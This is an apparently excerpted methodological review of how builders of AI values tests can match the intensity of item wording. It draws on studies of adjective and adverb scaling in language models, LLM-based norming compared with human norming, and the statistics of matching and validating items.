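English speakers readily say "good but not awesome" but would find "awesome but not good" strange. The weaker word naturally comes first in such phrases. Researchers used to count these phrases in large collections of text, but most pairs of adjectives never appear in one. On Cocos and colleagues' set, counting covered only 11 per cent of the pairs. A language model can give a probability to any phrase, including one that nobody has written.

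Lin and colleagues used 34 templates, such as "X but not Y", "not just X but Y" and "X, if not Y". They filled each one with both orders of a pair and compared the probabilities. For "X but not Y", the model ranks *good* below *awesome* if

P("good but not awesome") > P("awesome but not good")

They had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they instead asked it which of the two phrases was more natural and told it to answer "none" if both were equally unnatural. GPT-4's results therefore come from explicit judgements, which are closer to the ratings that test builders collect.

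The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and Flan-T5-xl is a later and larger Google model.

| Method and model | de Melo and Bansal | Cocos and colleagues | Wilkinson and Oates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector, BERT-large | 67.3 | 72.7 | 90.2 |
| Phrase probability, BERT-large | 56.9 | 55.8 | 73.8 |
| Difference vector, RoBERTa-large | 66.4 | 75.2 | 93.4 |
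| Phrase probability, RoBERTa-large | 52.4 | 58.5 | 75.4 |
| Phrase probability, Flan-T5-xl | 68.4 | 62.1 | 86.9 |
| Question about phrases, GPT-4 | 66.6 | 73.9 | 85.2 |

Lin and colleagues tried both activations and phrase probabilities on four models, and activations gave better rankings for all four. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the difference-vector method learns its direction from scales that people have already ranked, while the phrase method doesn't use human rankings. Still, the gap is wide, which suggests that a model can encode differences in strength that don't appear in its phrase probabilities.

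Lin and colleagues also obtained vectors by writing all the words of a half-scale in one string, such as "good great wonderful awesome", shuffling it ten times and averaging each word's vectors. This improved RoBERTa's rankings on every set, but BERT's results were mixed. They think contrast may explain the gain, since people also distinguish *good* from *awesome* more sharply when they see both. If so, rating one description alone may understate the contrast in a test item, where the model reads both options together.

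The phrase results in the table use whichever template scored best on each dataset. When Lin and colleagues instead chose the template using the other two datasets, Flan-T5-xl fell from 87 to 75 per cent on Wilkinson and Oates's set, and GPT-4 beat every phrase-probability result. Wilkinson and Oates's set has only 61 pairs, so GPT-4's score of 85 per cent (52 pairs) has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

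BERT-large has only 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but its activations ranked words about as well as GPT-4's answers did, so size didn't decide the results. Some of the remaining errors probably come from how researchers extract the ranking, and some from the datasets.

### Ties

A test builder who wants matched descriptions is looking for ties. Most ranking methods are bad at finding them because similarity scores and phrase probabilities are continuous and almost never come out equal, so nearly every pair that people consider tied counts as an error. This is probably one reason models did best on Wilkinson and Oates's set, which has no ties.

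Garí Soler and Apidianaki tried treating words with similar scores as tied. This slightly lowered the overall share of correctly ordered pairs, but slightly raised the correlation with people's rankings on the two datasets that contain ties. GPT-4 could answer "none", but it still did worst on the dataset with the most ties.

Essay grading shows how much ties can affect a model's agreement with human raters. In *LCES* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with human graders on 64 per cent of pairs from one collection of student essays, and on 80 per cent once the researchers excluded ties. In a second collection, agreement rose from 58 to 83 per cent when ties were excluded. A model may therefore be fairly good at picking the stronger of two items but much worse at recognising that they are equal.

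Human ties aren't fully reliable either. *Happy* and *pleased* are tied in de Melo and Bansal's dataset but occupy separate steps in Cocos and colleagues'. A tie may only mean that the difference was too small for two annotators to settle. For matching descriptions, ratings with margins of error are more useful than a ranking, because they show how large a difference could remain between two descriptions that look equal. A test builder also needs to know how often people agree when a model rates two descriptions as equal, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

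### Adverbs and nouns

Test items often contain adverbs of degree, as in "slightly harmful" or "completely ruined". Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, tested 24 adverbs on scales of likelihood (*maybe* to *definitely*), frequency (*never* to *always*) and degree (*hardly* to *completely*). They recorded the vectors of 40 common adjectives with and without each adverb, and used the average change to measure the adverb's effect. With this method, BERT and RoBERTa ordered only 53 to 64 per cent of adverb pairs correctly.

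This is worse than the results for adjectives, but the task was also different. The models had to rank words across full scales, with *hardly* and *completely* on the same line. The researchers also set the correct order themselves, using WordNet definitions and the linguistic literature, because no suitable human ranking existed. Ordinary speakers may therefore agree with the model's ranking in some of the cases counted as errors. The study is better evidence about the weaknesses of these older models than about adverbs in general.

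Ranking is also difficult because an adjective's scale can depend on the noun it describes. *Hot* lies between *warm* and *scalding* for a drink, but between *pretty* and *sexy* for a person. Even on a single scale, the standard for a word like *hot* depends on the noun. As Lorge and Pierrehumbert explain, someone who hears that water is hot infers that its temperature is well above what is typical for water.

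By the same reasoning, a terrible lie or injury is much worse than a typical one of its kind. Suppose a typical lie scores 3 for badness and lies usually vary by 1 point, while a typical injury scores 5 and injuries usually vary by 2. If *terrible* adds twice the usual variation to the typical score, a terrible lie scores 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and a terrible injury scores 5 + 2 × 2 = 9. Adding the same adjective to both nouns widens the gap between their scores from 2 points to 4.

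The adjective rankings can't show how the noun changes an adjective's strength, because the difference-vector method puts all the words on a half-scale into the same sentences, with the same nouns. The choice of sentences also made little difference to BERT's accuracy, which was 74 per cent on Cocos and colleagues' set with both carefully selected and random sentences. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT's vectors may carry a general strength for each word, whatever the context. To compare "a terrible lie" with "a terrible injury", the builder needs ratings of the whole phrases.

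### Newer models

GPT-4 is the latest model with published rankings of adjectives. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on adjective intensity and cites none later than 2024. Its own experiments use Wilkinson and Oates's scales to test whether 36 models understand that "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. Several fairly small models did, which suggests that they can use a scale when interpreting a sentence. But the test measures what "let alone" adds to the meaning, and the models don't have to separate *huge* from *gigantic*.

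The closest evidence from a recent model is in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026), which tested adverbs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and set the share of time as a number. Only the adverb varied, across ten from *slightly* to *drastically*. The model's choices had a rank correlation of .845 with the expected order, but the ten adverbs produced only five different typical values. *Slightly*, *marginally*, *somewhat* and *mildly* all led to 50 per cent, and *moderately* led to 45.

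When Tabach told the model the current share, the adverb's effect depended on that share. When the share started at 0 or 5 per cent, the stronger adverbs raised it by about 40 percentage points more than the weaker ones did. When it started at 75 per cent, all ten adverbs typically led to 80 per cent.

These results show that a high rank correlation can coexist with a complete failure to separate neighbouring words. They don't show that the model interprets *slightly* and *mildly* as equally strong. It had to choose an action, and without a starting share it may have defaulted to 50 per cent. Tabach also set the expected order himself and collected no human ratings.

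A builder who wants rankings from a current model must also decide how to ask for them. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found that models measured graded properties of texts, such as complexity and emotionality, better by comparing pairs of texts than by scoring them directly, because direct scores bunched around arbitrary numbers. Martínez and colleagues found the opposite when GPT-4o rated concreteness. Neither result settles which method is better for intensity, so it makes sense to test both against a small set of human judgements.

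Repeating the adjective tests would take little work, since the three datasets contain only 939 pairs in total. But all three have been public since 2018 or earlier, so the answers may be in a current model's training data. A new set of half-scales, ranked by people and kept offline until the test, would give a clearer result.

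## When can model ratings replace human norming?

A language model's ratings can replace people's when a test builder is cutting a large pool of candidate items down to a shortlist. The evidence doesn't support replacing people when the builder matches the final items, because a model can rate items well overall but not precisely enough to show whether two similar items are equally intense. Human ratings for so few items also cost little.

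### Screening, matching and correction

Screening removes unsuitable items from a large pool. A test builder with 2,000 descriptions of harm might keep only those with a severity rating above 5 out of 7. Mistakes at this stage matter little, because losing some good items still leaves enough, and later checks can catch bad ones that were kept.

Matching is more demanding, because the test builder treats two items as equal when their ratings are equal. Any difference the ratings miss remains in the test.

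The builder can also leave the intensities unequal and correct for them in the analysis, by estimating from the results how much intensity changed the model's choices and subtracting that effect. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024) note in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* that psycholinguists sometimes use ratings this way, as predictors in the analysis of the main experiment.

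The same rating error has different effects in each use:

| Use | Same error on every item | Random error | Error that differs by condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | moves the cut-off | loses some good items and keeps some bad ones | removes more items from one condition |
| Matching | harmless | leaves a gap if the pools have different means | leaves a gap as large as the error |
| Correction | harmless | removes only part of the effect of intensity | goes into the estimated value |

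If a model rates every item half a point too high, items with equal ratings are still equal on the human scale, so the ratings can still be used for matching. But screening is affected, because a cut-off of 5 on the model's scale corresponds to 4.5 on the human scale. A few human ratings can fix this. In one set-up, Amouyal and colleagues used human ratings of a tenth of the sentences, with a minimum of 15, to convert the model's scale to the human scale.

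Errors that differ by condition can also distort screening. Suppose a model underrates financial harms but not physical ones. A minimum severity cut-off will then discard too many financial harms, and the ones that remain will be unusually severe.

### Why items with equal ratings can differ in intensity

Here, an item's true intensity is the rating a very large human panel would give it. Each actual rating is the true intensity plus an error.

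Random rating errors average out across items if they didn't affect which items were chosen. With a typical error of 0.5 points and 50 items per condition, they would make the two conditions' means differ by about 0.1 points. With 200 items per condition, the difference would fall to about 0.05 points.

Matching items by their ratings can leave a real difference between the groups, because it selects items partly by their rating errors. Suppose a pool of injuries has a mean badness of 4.0, a pool of lies has a mean of 3.0, and a builder picks items rated 3.5 from both. An injury rated 3.5 is below average for its pool, so its rating is more likely to be too low than too high. A lie rated 3.5 is above average for its pool, so its rating is more likely to be too high. On average, the chosen injuries are therefore worse than the chosen lies, even though their ratings are equal.

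We can calculate the size of this gap. In a pool with mean *m* and reliability *k*, the best estimate of the true intensity of an item rated *x* is

*m* + *k*(*x* − *m*)

The estimate moves the rating part of the way back to the pool's mean, because only a share *k* of the variation in ratings is real. For items with the same rating *x* from pools with means *m*₁ and *m*₂, the difference between the estimates is

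[*m*₁ + *k*(*x* − *m*₁)] − [*m*₂ + *k*(*x* − *m*₂)] = (1 − *k*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

With means of 4.0 and 3.0 and a reliability of .8, the estimates are 3.6 for the injuries and 3.4 for the lies, a gap of 0.2. The gap doesn't depend on *x*, so it is the same whatever rating the builder matches on. Adding items doesn't shrink it either, and makes it easier to mistake for a difference in values, because a larger test has less of the random variation that might have hidden it.

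The derivation assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to true intensity. It also assumes that both pools have the same reliability and that ratings and true intensity have a straight-line relation, as they do when both follow a bell curve. The reliability that matters is the one within each pool, which is lower because each pool covers a narrower range than the dictionary. For example, ratings with a reliability of .95 over the dictionary have a reliability of only .8 in a pool where they spread half as widely.

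Human norms have this problem too. With pools one point apart, the 2013 norms would leave a gap of 0.09 for valence and 0.31 for arousal, even if the norms' published reliabilities of .91 and .69 held within each pool.

When a model does the rating, *k* should be the slope of the line that predicts people's ratings from the model's within a pool. Estimating this slope requires human data. Agreement between repeated runs can't replace it, because the model can repeat its mistakes. Even with the right slope, the formula works only if the model gets the average of each pool right.

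The builder can reduce the gap by starting with pools that have similar means, since the gap is proportional to the difference between the means. The builder can also match items on their estimated intensities instead of their raw ratings. In the example, an injury rated 3.5 would go with a lie rated 3.75, because both have an estimated intensity of 3.6. The most direct check is to have new people rate the chosen items. Their errors didn't affect which items were chosen, so their ratings will show the gap. Asking the same model again won't reveal it, because most of the model's errors will recur.

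Correcting for intensity in the analysis leaves the same gap as matching. Suppose each point of true intensity changes the strength of a preference by *b*. Random error in the ratings shrinks the estimate of this effect to *kb*. The analysis then subtracts *kb*(*m*₁ − *m*₂) when it should subtract *b*(*m*₁ − *m*₂), which leaves (1 − *k*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂) points of intensity uncorrected. Unlike with matching, a builder who knows *k* can fix this without changing any items, by dividing the estimated effect by *k* and repeating the analysis.

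### Errors that differ between conditions

Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, looked for patterns in GPT-4's errors. In one set of verb pairs, GPT-4 overrated the similarity of antonyms by 2.53 points on average. It also overrated the similarity of other complementary verbs, such as *win* and *defeat*. On another set, its errors were larger for concrete words than for abstract ones.

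Trott's results for ambiguous words show how such errors affect matching. People and GPT-4 rated how related the uses of a word were in 672 pairs of sentences. Some pairs used the word in the same sense, as in "brain cell" and "skin cell", and others in different senses, as in "brain cell" and "prison cell". When GPT-4 rated a pair 3, the expected human rating was about 3.3 for same-sense pairs and 2.3 for different-sense pairs. If a researcher matched the two kinds of pair at that GPT-4 rating, their expected human ratings would still differ by almost a point.

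By the usual standard, GPT-4 did very well on this dataset. Its ratings had a rank correlation of .82 with the human averages, while a typical person's ratings correlated .79 with the average of the other people's. A model can therefore agree with the human average better than a typical person does and still be unsafe for matching.

The selection effect may explain part of the one-point gap, since uses with the same sense are presumably more related on average. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in each of its 20 largest errors GPT-4 overrated a pair with different senses, such as "red cape" and "rocky cape".

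Agreement can also vary with subject matter. Mangiaterra and colleagues compared Italian metaphors about mental qualities, such as "parents are shields", with metaphors about physical ones, such as "some singers are nightingales". GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated .77 with people's for the mental metaphors and .60 for the physical ones. With 62 metaphors of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. Test builders should still check for such differences, because tests of values usually compare kinds of harm or benefit, and a model may well rate some kinds more accurately than others.

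### Can a model pretest sentences?

Psycholinguists often need sentences that are equally plausible, so that a difference in reading time comes from the grammar being studied rather than from how strange the events are. Amouyal and colleagues tested whether models could replace the people who normally rate candidate sentences for plausibility. Their study is the closest published parallel to norming items for a test of values.

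Each model gave 20 ratings to every sentence in four sets that people had rated from 1 to 7 for plausibility. When the prompt included examples that resembled the sentences, GPT-4's average ratings correlated .78 to .92 with people's. Two halves of the human ratings correlated .87 to .94 with each other.

The researchers then used three of the four sets to check whether selecting sentences by GPT-4's ratings would keep the same ones as selecting by people's ratings. On two of the sets, a cut-off on GPT-4's ratings kept most of the plausible sentences and very few implausible ones. On the third, which had the lowest correlation of the three, a cut-off could keep about half the plausible sentences, but 10 to 20 per cent of the sentences kept would be implausible. GPT-4's ratings also worked well for picking out implausible sentences.

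The model's ratings could not replace human ratings for matching sentences. The researchers had 40 pairs of simple sentences, such as "The nurse fetched the patient" and "The nurse fetched the intern", with 40 human ratings per sentence. They counted a pair as matched if a t-test found no significant difference between people's ratings of the two sentences. They then looked for a cut-off for the difference between the model's ratings that would accept the same pairs.

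No cut-off worked well. As the cut-off loosened, precision, the share of accepted pairs that people's ratings also accepted, soon fell to .40–.45. The best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of matched pairs found, was .55 out of 1. The model's ratings of single sentences correlated .79 with people's, but the differences within pairs correlated only .31. Paired sentences share most of their words, so much of what a model rates easily probably cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. The same would happen with "a terrible lie" and "a terrible injury", which share the word "terrible".

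The abstract attributes this failure even to GPT-4, but the pair test used the older GPT-3.5-Turbo because it had the highest correlation on those sentences. GPT-4's correlation was slightly lower, at .78, so it would probably not have done much better. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models may do better.

Fine-tuning GPT-4 on human ratings didn't generally help. When the researchers trained it on three of the sets and tested it on the fourth, its correlation with human ratings fell in three of the four tests, in one case from .92 to .62. Conde and colleagues report better results from fine-tuning on words of the same kind as those to be rated. A builder fine-tuning a model therefore needs human ratings of similar items, and using ratings from other studies may make the model agree less with people.

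The human benchmark also has a weakness, because a t-test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two sentences are equal. A small panel can miss even a large difference. When researchers apply the same test to a model's repeated answers, a trivial difference could come out as significant, because GPT-4's 20 ratings of a sentence varied far less than ratings from different people.

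### Do model ratings lead to the same conclusions?

A substitution analysis repeats a statistical analysis with the model's ratings in place of people's to see whether the conclusions change. For a test builder who plans to correct for intensity in the analysis, this is more informative than a correlation between model and human ratings.

Trott used the method on ratings of iconicity (how much a word's form resembles its meaning, as in *slurp*). He estimated how eight properties of words, such as frequency and the age at which people learn them, relate to iconicity. Switching from human to GPT-4 ratings didn't reverse any of the eight relationships, but it significantly changed the size of three. For the ambiguous words, it weakened four of the five relationships.

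Correlations between properties were less stable. For 379 ambiguous words with their senses specified, valence and arousal correlated at .31 in people's ratings and −.16 in GPT-4's. If a test builder corrects for both, the relationship between those two variables would therefore depend on whether the ratings came from people or GPT-4.

In the metaphor study, Mangiaterra and colleagues found that GPT-4o's familiarity ratings were about as good as human ratings at predicting how fast people judged whether a metaphor made sense. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings also predicted one measure of brain activity. Human ratings of how easily a metaphor calls up a mental picture predicted that activity too, but none of the models' ratings of the same property did.

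Siew, Chang and Wong (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, applied the method to words found only in Singapore English, such as *shiok* and *makan*. GPT-4o and students in Singapore rated the same 283 words and phrases. GPT-4o's valence ratings correlated at .42 with the students' when the prompt didn't mention Singapore English, and at .78 when it did. With the prompt that mentioned it, the correlations were .69 for concreteness, .59 for arousal and .39 for humour.

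The researchers next measured how quickly 56 people recognised 135 of the words and used each set of ratings to predict those times. The table shows how many milliseconds faster people were for each standard deviation of a rating.

| Property | Human ratings | GPT-4o ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 20* | 5 |
| Arousal | 28* | 11 |
| Concreteness | 24* | 23* |
| Humour | 14 | 32* |

*Statistically significant.

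In the analysis with human ratings, responses were faster for positive and arousing words, and humour didn't matter. Humour mattered most in the analysis with GPT-4o's ratings, where neither valence nor arousal had a significant effect. The two analyses fitted the response times almost equally well, so a test builder who checked only the overall fit would have missed that they attributed the effects to different properties. In a test of values, a builder who made the same mistake could take an effect of intensity for an effect of values.

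The evidence from this study is weaker than it looks in the table. The valence estimates of 20 and 5 milliseconds have margins of error of about 20 milliseconds, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance, as could the difference for humour. The study can show that a correlation of .78 doesn't guarantee the same conclusions, but 135 words are too few to show how often the conclusions would change.

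### Replacing human ratings or adding to them

Conde and colleagues recommend that researchers use model ratings only to supplement human ones, and not rely on them for items that no person has rated. Trott, one of those colleagues, had earlier called it premature to replace human raters. He suggested, for example, collecting five human ratings per word instead of ten and combining them with the model's. He also warned that without human data for comparison, norms could drift towards the models' biases.

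Others are more willing to replace people. Mangiaterra and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT models can "validly and reliably replace – or augment" human raters of metaphors, though in their conclusion they mention only augmenting. Martínez and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human ratings, then published its estimates for a whole vocabulary, including many words and phrases that no person had rated.

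The two camps overlap, since four of the guide's ten authors have also published model estimates for over 100,000 Spanish words. The guide also describes a procedure that ends with a fine-tuned model rating words for which no human data exist, which is hard to reconcile with its recommendation. The camps mainly disagree about whether every item needs a human rating or checking a sample is enough.

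Whether model ratings can replace human norming depends on what the ratings are for. Nobody is likely to pay for human ratings of every word and phrase in a language, and users of a huge list can tolerate some bad entries. But a test of values may have only a few dozen items. Each item affects the result, and people can rate them all in an afternoon.

The error also depends on how the builder combines the model's ratings with human ones. Conde and colleagues mention averaging the model's rating with the human mean, or counting the model as one more rater. Suppose a model overrates one condition by 0.4 points, and ten people rate the same items without bias. Using the model alone leaves an error of 0.4, and averaging it with the human mean leaves 0.2. Counting it as an eleventh rater leaves about 0.04. This last option is safe, but it saves almost no human rating work.

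One way to set the weight is to estimate how many human raters a model's rating is equivalent to. Amouyal and colleagues suggest treating each model answer as an average over several people, and estimating how many by dividing the variance of human ratings by the variance of the model's. But low variance doesn't make a rating accurate. A model that answered 4 to every question would have no variance, so its answer would count as the average of infinitely many people. Trott used a better measure in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*: the number of human raters whose average correlates with published norms as closely as GPT-4's ratings do. However, this number describes a whole dataset and doesn't show whether the model's errors differ by condition.

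Formal tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator have a similar limit. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced one that needs only a modest number of human-annotated examples. In trials with six models on ten datasets, it found that models could sometimes replace people. It was designed for data in which the same people annotate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to data in which different people annotate different items, as is usual in norming. The procedure has three steps:

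1. Draw a random sample of items, and several human ratings for each.
2. Replace one human rating per item with the model's.
3. Repeat this many times, and check whether the mixed panels agree with one another no worse than the all-human panels do.

About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the cases tried on real data.

Passing this test supports using the model as one rater on a panel, but not replacing the whole panel with it. Passing is also weak evidence that the conditions are matched. People's ratings of the same word vary so much that a model overrating one condition by 0.2 points would hardly stand out, so it could pass the test and still leave the conditions unequal.

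### How to validate a set of items

Researchers who match test items on a model's ratings can check the match by collecting new human ratings. These should cover a random sample of items from each condition of the final set. Ratings of other words don't show whether the selection has left a difference in intensity between conditions.

Conde and colleagues advise starting with 12 raters and aiming for a reliability of at least .8. If the reliability is lower and no rater seems careless, a version of the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters needed, as a multiple of the current number:

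0.8(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − 0.8)]

where *r* is the reliability so far. If 12 raters reach only .6, the multiple is 2.67, which means 32 raters in total. (The guide's own example gives about 19, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

The raters also have to be people. Conde and colleagues warn that participants can now use tools that fill in rating scales with a model's answers. They suggest checking that no participant's ratings agree more with a popular model's ratings than with those of the other participants. Without this check, a builder could end up validating one model against another.

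The builder should decide how large a gap in intensity is acceptable before looking at the results. Suppose a pilot shows that one point of intensity changes how often the tested model picks an option by 10 percentage points, and the builder wants to detect 5-percentage-point differences in values. A gap of 0.25 points in intensity could then produce half of such a difference, which might be the most the builder can accept. The conditions are shown to be equivalent only if the whole margin of error around the measured gap lies between −0.25 and 0.25. With too few ratings, the margin of error is wide and the items fail this test, though they would have passed a t-test.

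For a very large test, people can rate only a sample. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for this situation. It takes the model's average over all the items and corrects it by the average difference between human and model ratings in the sample. For the gap between two conditions,

estimated gap = gap in the model's ratings of all items + (average correction in condition 1 − average correction in condition 2)

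where each correction is a human rating minus the model's rating of the same item. If the builder has matched the conditions on the model's ratings, the first term is zero, and the estimate depends entirely on whether the model's errors differ by condition.

Suppose each condition has 1,000 items, and people rate 40 from each. On average, their ratings exceed the model's by 0.3 points in condition 1 and 0.1 in condition 2, so the estimated gap is 0.2. If the corrections have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each condition, the 90 per cent margin of error is about 0.18, so the true gap could be from 0.02 to 0.38. The top of that range exceeds the acceptable 0.25, so the builder has to collect more ratings or replace some items.

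The method gives valid estimates even if the model's ratings are poor, provided people rate a large enough random sample of the items, because their ratings correct the model's average error. Good model ratings only make the estimates more precise. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, people would have to rate four times as many items to reach the same precision without the model. This gain disappears when all the items have nearly the same model rating, because the model's ratings then don't help predict which items people will find stronger.

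Prediction-powered inference supports a claim about the average gap across pairs, but not about any single pair. Two conditions can have equal means even when half the pairs favour one and half the other. If the builder wants to interpret the tested model's answer to a particular item, people need to rate both descriptions in that item.

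## Should items be matched on the intensity people perceive or the one the tested model represents?

Items should be matched on the intensity the tested model represents if the test builder wants to know what caused that model's choice, and on the intensity people perceive if the builder wants to know whether the model chooses well among outcomes as people understand them. These aims lead to different items because models don't represent every phrase as people do, and they also differ from one another.

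### The argument for the tested model's intensity

The argument has three premises:

1. A difference in wording distorts a test only if it changes the tested model's choice.
2. A word's strength can change the choice only through the strength that the model encodes for it.
3. A model may encode different strengths for two phrases that people find equally strong.

If all three are true, equal human ratings don't rule out an effect of wording. Call the human-perceived intensity of a description *h*, the model-represented intensity *m*, and the model's deviation from people *d* = *m* − *h*. For two descriptions,

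*m*₁ − *m*₂ = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)

Matching on human ratings sets the first bracket to zero and leaves the second. Recruiting more human raters makes *h* more precise but has no effect on *d*.

It is hard to decide what counts as intensity. A model might encode "a terrible lie" as unusually strong because it encodes *terrible* as a very strong word, or because it gives honesty a lot of weight. In the second case, the extra strength reflects the value being tested, so matching on it would remove what the test is meant to measure. The argument therefore supports matching on the strength that the wording adds, though this is hard to separate from how bad the act is.

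### The argument for human-perceived intensity

This argument rests on how people use test results:

1. A test of values ends in a claim such as "this model would rather prevent a lie than an equally serious injury", and readers take those words in their ordinary public sense.
2. Builders often compare several models, and the comparison is easiest to interpret if every model gets the same items.
3. Developers retest models after further training, and a change in the score should come from a change in the model, not in the items.

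Human ratings meet all three needs. Matching on each model's own intensity gives different models different items, and a model's items can change whenever its intensities do. Suppose a model encodes a certain lie and a certain injury at 6, so the builder pairs them. After further training, the model encodes the lie at 8, and the builder now pairs it with a different injury that the model also encodes at 8. If the model splits its choices evenly both times, its score stays the same, even though it now puts the lie ahead of the first injury, which it used to treat as equal.

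The weakness of matching items on human ratings is that the model may not use the words in their usual sense. Someone who mistakenly thinks *grave* means "slight" might let "a grave injury" happen to prevent a moderate one, and still have ordinary values. Human ratings can't distinguish such a misunderstanding from a difference in values. Giving every model the same items has a similar limit, because the same pair can be balanced for one model and lopsided for another.

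### Pairs on which the two targets disagree

People might rate "a terrible lie" and "a bad injury" both at 6, while the tested model encodes the lie at 8 and the injury at 6. If the model weights injuries one point more than lies, the earlier formula gives −1 + 2 = +1, so the model prevents the lie.

This pair is misleading as evidence about why the model chose as it did, because the adjective decided the choice. But the result correctly predicts what the model will do when someone uses these words to describe two harms that people consider equally serious. A company that wants a model to prioritise written complaints may care about that behaviour whatever its cause.

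In the reverse case, the model encodes both descriptions at 6, while people rate the lie 8 and the injury 6. The total is −1 + 0 = −1, so the model prevents the injury. Because the represented strengths are equal, the choice correctly shows that the model gives injuries more weight. By the human ratings, however, the model let the worse outcome happen. A test builder with only those ratings couldn't tell whether the model undervalues honesty or encodes the lie as milder than people do.

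Saying that a model values one thing over another usually means that the value itself, not the wording, causes its choices, and matching items on human ratings alone doesn't establish this. But matching items separately for each model makes results hard to compare. A reasonable compromise is to match all items on human ratings, then check whether remaining differences in how the tested model represents their intensity could explain its choices. If the model favours honesty on pairs matched by human ratings but not on pairs matched by its own representation, wording is a likely explanation.

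### Precedents from human experiments

Psycholinguists try to norm their materials on the population they will test. In *Native speakers kick buckets, but learners kick doors*, an eye-tracking study of idioms, the researchers planned to test both native and non-native speakers of English, so they normed the materials on both. Twenty native speakers in the United States and 20 Norwegians rated how familiar they were with 31 idioms, from 1 (very familiar) to 7 (very unfamiliar). The native speakers averaged 1.86 and the Norwegians 2.54, a difference the researchers would have missed if they had normed on Americans alone.

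None of those raters took part in the eye-tracking experiment. *Would you respect a norm if it sounds foreign?* also used different people as raters and participants. Fourteen native Spanish speakers from Spain rated how wrong it was to break each of 15 social norms, from 0 to 10, and the study dropped the three norms with average ratings below 7.10.

This practice doesn't correct for each participant's deviations, but an experiment with many participants averages them out. Suppose a participant's view of how two descriptions compare typically differs from the population's by 1 point. Across 40 participants, the average deviation would typically be 1/√40, or about 0.16 points. A test of a single model has, in effect, one participant, so the full deviation remains even if the builder runs the model 40 times. Adding items helps unless the deviations are mostly in the same direction, as they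 would be if the model overrated most descriptions of lies.

Pain researchers often go further and adjust the stimulus to each participant. This can be necessary because people can rate the same stimulus very differently. In *Cerebral processing of sharp mechanical pain measured with arterial spin labeling*, 19 people received a stimulus of the same force, and their pain ratings ranged from 8 to 75 out of 100. *A Sham-Controlled Study of Neurofeedback for Pain Management* set the temperature separately for each person, starting at 10°C and changing it one degree at a time until the person could bear the cold for four minutes and rated the pain between 4 and 6 out of 10.

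Some researchers also match different kinds of sensation within each participant, which is much like matching a lie with an injury. In *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity*, participants rated painful laser pulses and painless electrical ones. The researchers paired each laser pulse with the electrical pulse that the same person had rated most similarly, and dropped the laser pulse if no electrical pulse was rated within half a point of it. After matching, the average ratings were 4.33 for the laser pulses and 4.34 for the electrical ones.

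A single current for everyone would have worked badly. In *Brain regions preferentially responding to transient and iso-intense painful or tactile stimuli*, which used the same approach, the stronger electrical pulses ranged from 2.8 to 33 milliamps across participants.

Some research on moral choice also adjusts intensity for each participant. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had people trade money for themselves against electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment* used a similar task, with the shock set to the level each participant had earlier rated 8 on a scale from 0 ("not painful") to 10 ("unbearable"). Without this adjustment, someone who barely felt the shocks could look callous for accepting them.

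Not all such studies adjust the shock. For *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, 30 people who weren't in the main experiment rated shocks of up to 9 milliamps, and the researchers then chose a range of 6 to 9 milliamps for the experiment. This is equivalent to matching items on a human panel's ratings, and it doesn't show how strong the shocks felt to each person who had to choose.

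The pain studies support matching on the tested model's intensity, but the parallel is imperfect. A pain researcher can report the temperature or current along with the rating, so readers know what each participant received. Words have no such physical measure, and the closest substitute is how strong a stated group of people finds them. A builder who matches on the model's intensity should therefore also report human ratings, or readers won't know how serious the alternatives were in ordinary terms. Pain researchers also treat a person's rating as a direct measure of the pain, but a model's stated rating may differ from the intensity that affects its choices.

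### Whose perception counts as human?

Norms reflect the views of the people who rated the words, so a builder who matches items on the 2013 norms is using one group's views. Those raters were US residents, about 60 per cent of them women and more than half aged 30 or younger.

Within the group, men's and women's average ratings correlated .79 for valence and .52 for arousal. Much of this disagreement is probably noise, because dividing the raters leaves few ratings per word in each subgroup. The correlations were similar between older and younger raters (.82 for valence and .50 for arousal) and between raters with more and less education (.83 and .47).

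Warriner and colleagues report that in most of these comparisons, fewer than 100 words per dimension differed significantly between groups. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 139 such words out of 13,915, so the count is no evidence of real differences. The kinds of word involved are better evidence, because the gender differences clustered around sex, violence and other taboo topics. For example, men generally gave weapons happier ratings than women did. They consider the overall averages valid for most purposes but advise taking gender into account for those topics, which would include test items about violence.

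Later norms show closer agreement. In the *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)*, men's and women's ratings correlated .94 for valence and .82 for arousal. *The Affective Norms for Polish Short Texts (ANPST) Database Properties* reports a correlation of .93 for the valence of short Polish texts, which resemble test items more than single words do.

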